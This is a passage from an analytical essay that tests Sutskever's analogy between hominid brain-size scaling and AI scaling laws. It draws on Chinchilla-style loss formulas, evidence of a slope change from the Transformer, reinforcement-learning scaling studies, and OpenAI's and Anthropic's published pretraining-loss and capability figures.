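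Sutskever talked at length about brains and evolution in the interview, but he mentioned hominids only once, when he said that human emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors and were then "fine-tuned a little bit while we were hominids, just a bit". Here he stressed what humans share with other mammals, whereas the slide had stressed a break. But he thought that the human concern for social standing had evolved recently and fast, and he called it a mystery how the genome could encode such an abstract desire.

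He also explained how he decides what to borrow from the brain. He suspects that the brain's folds don't matter, whereas neurons seem fundamental to him because there are so many. This goes a little further than his answer to the questioner at NeurIPS, but it is still modest, since everything he listed (neurons, connections that change, learning from experience) has been part of AI for decades.

His main comparison with humans was now about learning. He argued that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. Sutskever inferred that humans "might have just better machine learning, period". He called the human ability "a proof that it can be done", much as he had called the hominid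 line a precedent a year earlier, and estimated that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. When asked how such a system would work, he said he had "a lot of opinions" but was not free to discuss them.

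## Does the comparison hold for AI scaling?

The comparison holds insofar as both graphs plot power laws, whose exponents can change. Otherwise it is loose, because Sutskever did not say which AI quantity corresponds to body mass. The clearest measured change of exponent in language models came with the Transformer, a network design from 2017, seven years before the talk. Nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning or longer reasoning changes the exponent again. Pretraining has continued, and at OpenAI it improved much faster in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

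### What would stand for body mass

The vertical axis of an AI scaling plot shows error, which measures performance, however crudely. Brain mass does not measure ability at all.

The obvious way to draw the comparison, with compute as body size and performance as brain size, is flawed. Developers buy compute to lower a model's error, but no animal grows a bigger body to get a bigger brain. Within a hominin species, heavier individuals did not even have larger brains.

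A more literal version of the comparison plots a model's parameter count, in place of brain size, against compute. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the best model size grows as about the 0.73 power of the available compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the exponent to about 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which left more of the compute for extra data. Models got better for the same compute even though the line became shallower, so a steeper slope on this plot is not what a developer wants.

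Until someone chooses between these readings, it is unclear what measurement would confirm that AI had found its own hominid slope.

### The formula when data stops growing

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each ingredient in 2020. Error fell as the 0.076 power of parameters, the 0.095 power of data and the 0.050 power of compute, provided nothing else was the bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues combined parameters and data in one formula:

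L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible error. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

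If the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) grow together, both terms shrink. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking and limits how far the loss can fall. The table applies the paper's constants to its own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Change from Chinchilla | Compute | Reducible error | Reduction |
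|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.247 | – |
| 10× parameters, 10× data | 100× | 0.124 | 50% |
| 100× parameters, same data | 100× | 0.181 | 27% |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | Unlimited | 0.163 | 34% |

With a hundred times the compute, a developer can halve the reducible error if the data can grow too, but can remove only about a quarter of it if the data is fixed. Other researchers have disputed the constants, so the table shows the general pattern more reliably than the exact values.

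The formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality, which matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because errors measured after training on different datasets are hard to compare. At 10^19 operations of training compute, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

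The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Later datasets draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to choose the useful parts. Developers have therefore got much more out of "one internet" than its size would suggest. But Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, and they did not test whether synthetic data can replace new text. If it can't, they think pretraining will stall, because "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much".

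### Slope and intercept in AI

If reducible error falls as C^-0.05, where C is compute, then ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the error would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

A training method that is ten times as efficient lowers the whole line, which gives small and large developers alike the equivalent of ten times the compute. But if the exponent changes from 0.05 to 0.10, compute C gives the same error that C² gave before, because C^-0.10 = (C²)^-0.05, where C is measured in multiples of the compute at which the old and new lines cross. Halving the error then takes only about a thousand times the compute.

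| Compute (crossing point = 1) | Error, old method | Error, 10× efficiency | Error, exponent 0.10 | Compute the old method needs to match exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 10 billion |

The two improvements give the same error at ten times the crossing point, much as the two invented brain lines nearly met at 10 kg. Below the crossing point, the method with the steeper slope does worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tried it only on small models might well drop it.

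### The slope change of 2017

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested real networks for this difference. They trained small Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le used the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, in their 2014 paper. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the irreducible error from the total error and plotted the rest against training compute.

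The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This widening gap suggests that the two architectures have different scaling exponents. If the fitted lines hold up to the compute of a large 2023 training run, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would improve compute efficiency by a factor of about 352 at that scale.

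By contrast, the exponent hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017. Most of the individual changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain at any scale they tried. In terms of the example above, these changes lowered the line but hardly changed its slope. Hoffmann's correction to the balance of parameters and data falls in between, because its benefit grows with compute but can't be described as a simple change of exponent.

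The factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The fits start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10^22, about a million times higher. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than Transformers, and better settings could narrow the gap. The evidence that the gap grows is stronger than the evidence for its size.

Still, this is a closer precedent for Sutskever's purpose than the hominids, because it comes from AI and plots error against compute. It also complicates his account. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were Transformers, so the change in slope came before the age of pretraining, and what he called "the first thing that we figured out how to scale" already had the steeper slope.

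The size of an advantage also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, with LSTMs and ordinary Transformers. As training runs grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about a factor of two. Similarly, the human brain looks exceptional relative to body mass but ordinary relative to its number of neurons.

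Developers would still need to buy compute if the slope became steeper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. In that case, a steeper slope would favor the laboratories with the largest computers, which fits poorly with Sutskever's later talk of a return to research.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

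Gundlach and colleagues only covered innovations up to 2023, so they left out reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, the two methods that have changed AI most since then. Both improve results as developers spend more on them. But researchers usually plot those results as test scores, and the slope of a score cannot be compared directly with the slope of an error.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They plotted the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 problems kept out of training against the compute used for reinforcement learning. A power law fitted less reliably than an S-shaped curve:

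R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds very little.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. Most of the usual adjustments changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

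A success rate cannot exceed 1, so any curve must eventually flatten, but a ceiling of 0.61 is well below that limit. Each curve also describes only one model and one set of problems. Larger models had higher ceilings, and a developer can always add harder problems. The results make reinforcement learning more predictable, but they don't show that it follows a power law like pretraining's, let alone a steeper one.

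In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reached a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's published charts. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. The line for reinforcement learning is therefore half as steep as the line for inference when test scores are plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a mathematics contest used as a benchmark, 100 times more training took OpenAI's o1 from about 33% to 66%.

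Such increases were affordable because developers started with very little reinforcement learning compute. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute, developers can't afford to scale it by another factor of 10,000. Ord expects most further gains from this approach to need much longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. This is a second way to scale, but neither of Ord's two lines shows pretraining error.

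Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A single multiplier like this describes a better intercept. Showing whether the benefit grows with scale would require estimates at several scales.

The best-known steeper line in recent AI plots capability against time rather than compute. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Spending on AI was also rising during those months, and progress can speed up for that reason even if a given amount of compute achieves no more than before. The fossil record presents the same problem because species of different ages are plotted on one line.

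In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) later split this trend by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. The writer suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

### How far pretraining has ended

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should track their models' pretraining error and gave OpenAI's own figures, which measure the same kind of error as L above on code kept out of training. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

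Most of the later fall in pretraining error is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the error barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It dropped after that. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates the decline at about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

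Sutskever spoke during a lull at OpenAI, his former company, that ended about fourteen months later. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as support for what he had already been saying, but wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company found a steeper scaling law or increased compute quickly under the old one.

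In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argued for the second possibility, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. This explanation fits the timing without requiring a new law. The drop may also be less important than it looks. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broader capability indices show no matching break.

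Anthropic replied with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, known for the 2020 scaling laws, welcomed OpenAI's openness but objected that pretraining error misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) support his objection. GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining error, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower error, 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137.

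Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, though a reply pointed out that the largest models may have used more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, but that compute was still an important foundation for research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This supports Sutskever's expectation that researchers would find other ways forward, but Anthropic has not published the measurements that would show whether better algorithms changed the slope of the scaling curve or repeatedly improved its intercept.

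So pretraining has not ended. At OpenAI, it contributed little to progress from 2023 to late 2025 and a good deal in 2026. Sutskever hedged his forecast too heavily for these figures to refute it, but they are evidence against reading his talk as a claim that pretraining had already stopped improving models.

### What one precedent can show

Even if the hominin slope is real, the comparison applies to AI only if trained networks have a counterpart to whatever allowed the exponent to change in brains, and the graph does not show that they do.

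The graph also can't be used to estimate how often lineages move to a new slope. A biologist would have to count the lineages that didn't, and Sutskever showed only the one that interested him. That lineage is our own, and any species capable of drawing such a graph would probably find its own brain in an unusual place on it, however rare such departures are. The graph doesn't help predict timing either, because the hominin change took at least hundreds of thousands of years and there is no way to convert those into years of research.

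One difference between the cases favours Sutskever. AI researchers are trying to improve the scaling exponent and can test many designs in a year, whereas evolution had no such goal. This is a good reason to expect faster discoveries in AI, but it does not depend on the slide. The Transformer gives more direct support because it changed the exponent. Like the hominid case, though, it is a single success, and Gundlach and colleagues found no second change of exponent among the later improvements they tested.

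Sutskever's defenders can reply that he was only pointing to a precedent, which doesn't require a mechanism, matching axes or a timetable. If so, most of the objections above don't apply, and his point is a modest one that few AI researchers would have disputed. But he also said "without doubt", a stronger claim that needed evidence about the methods researchers were trying.
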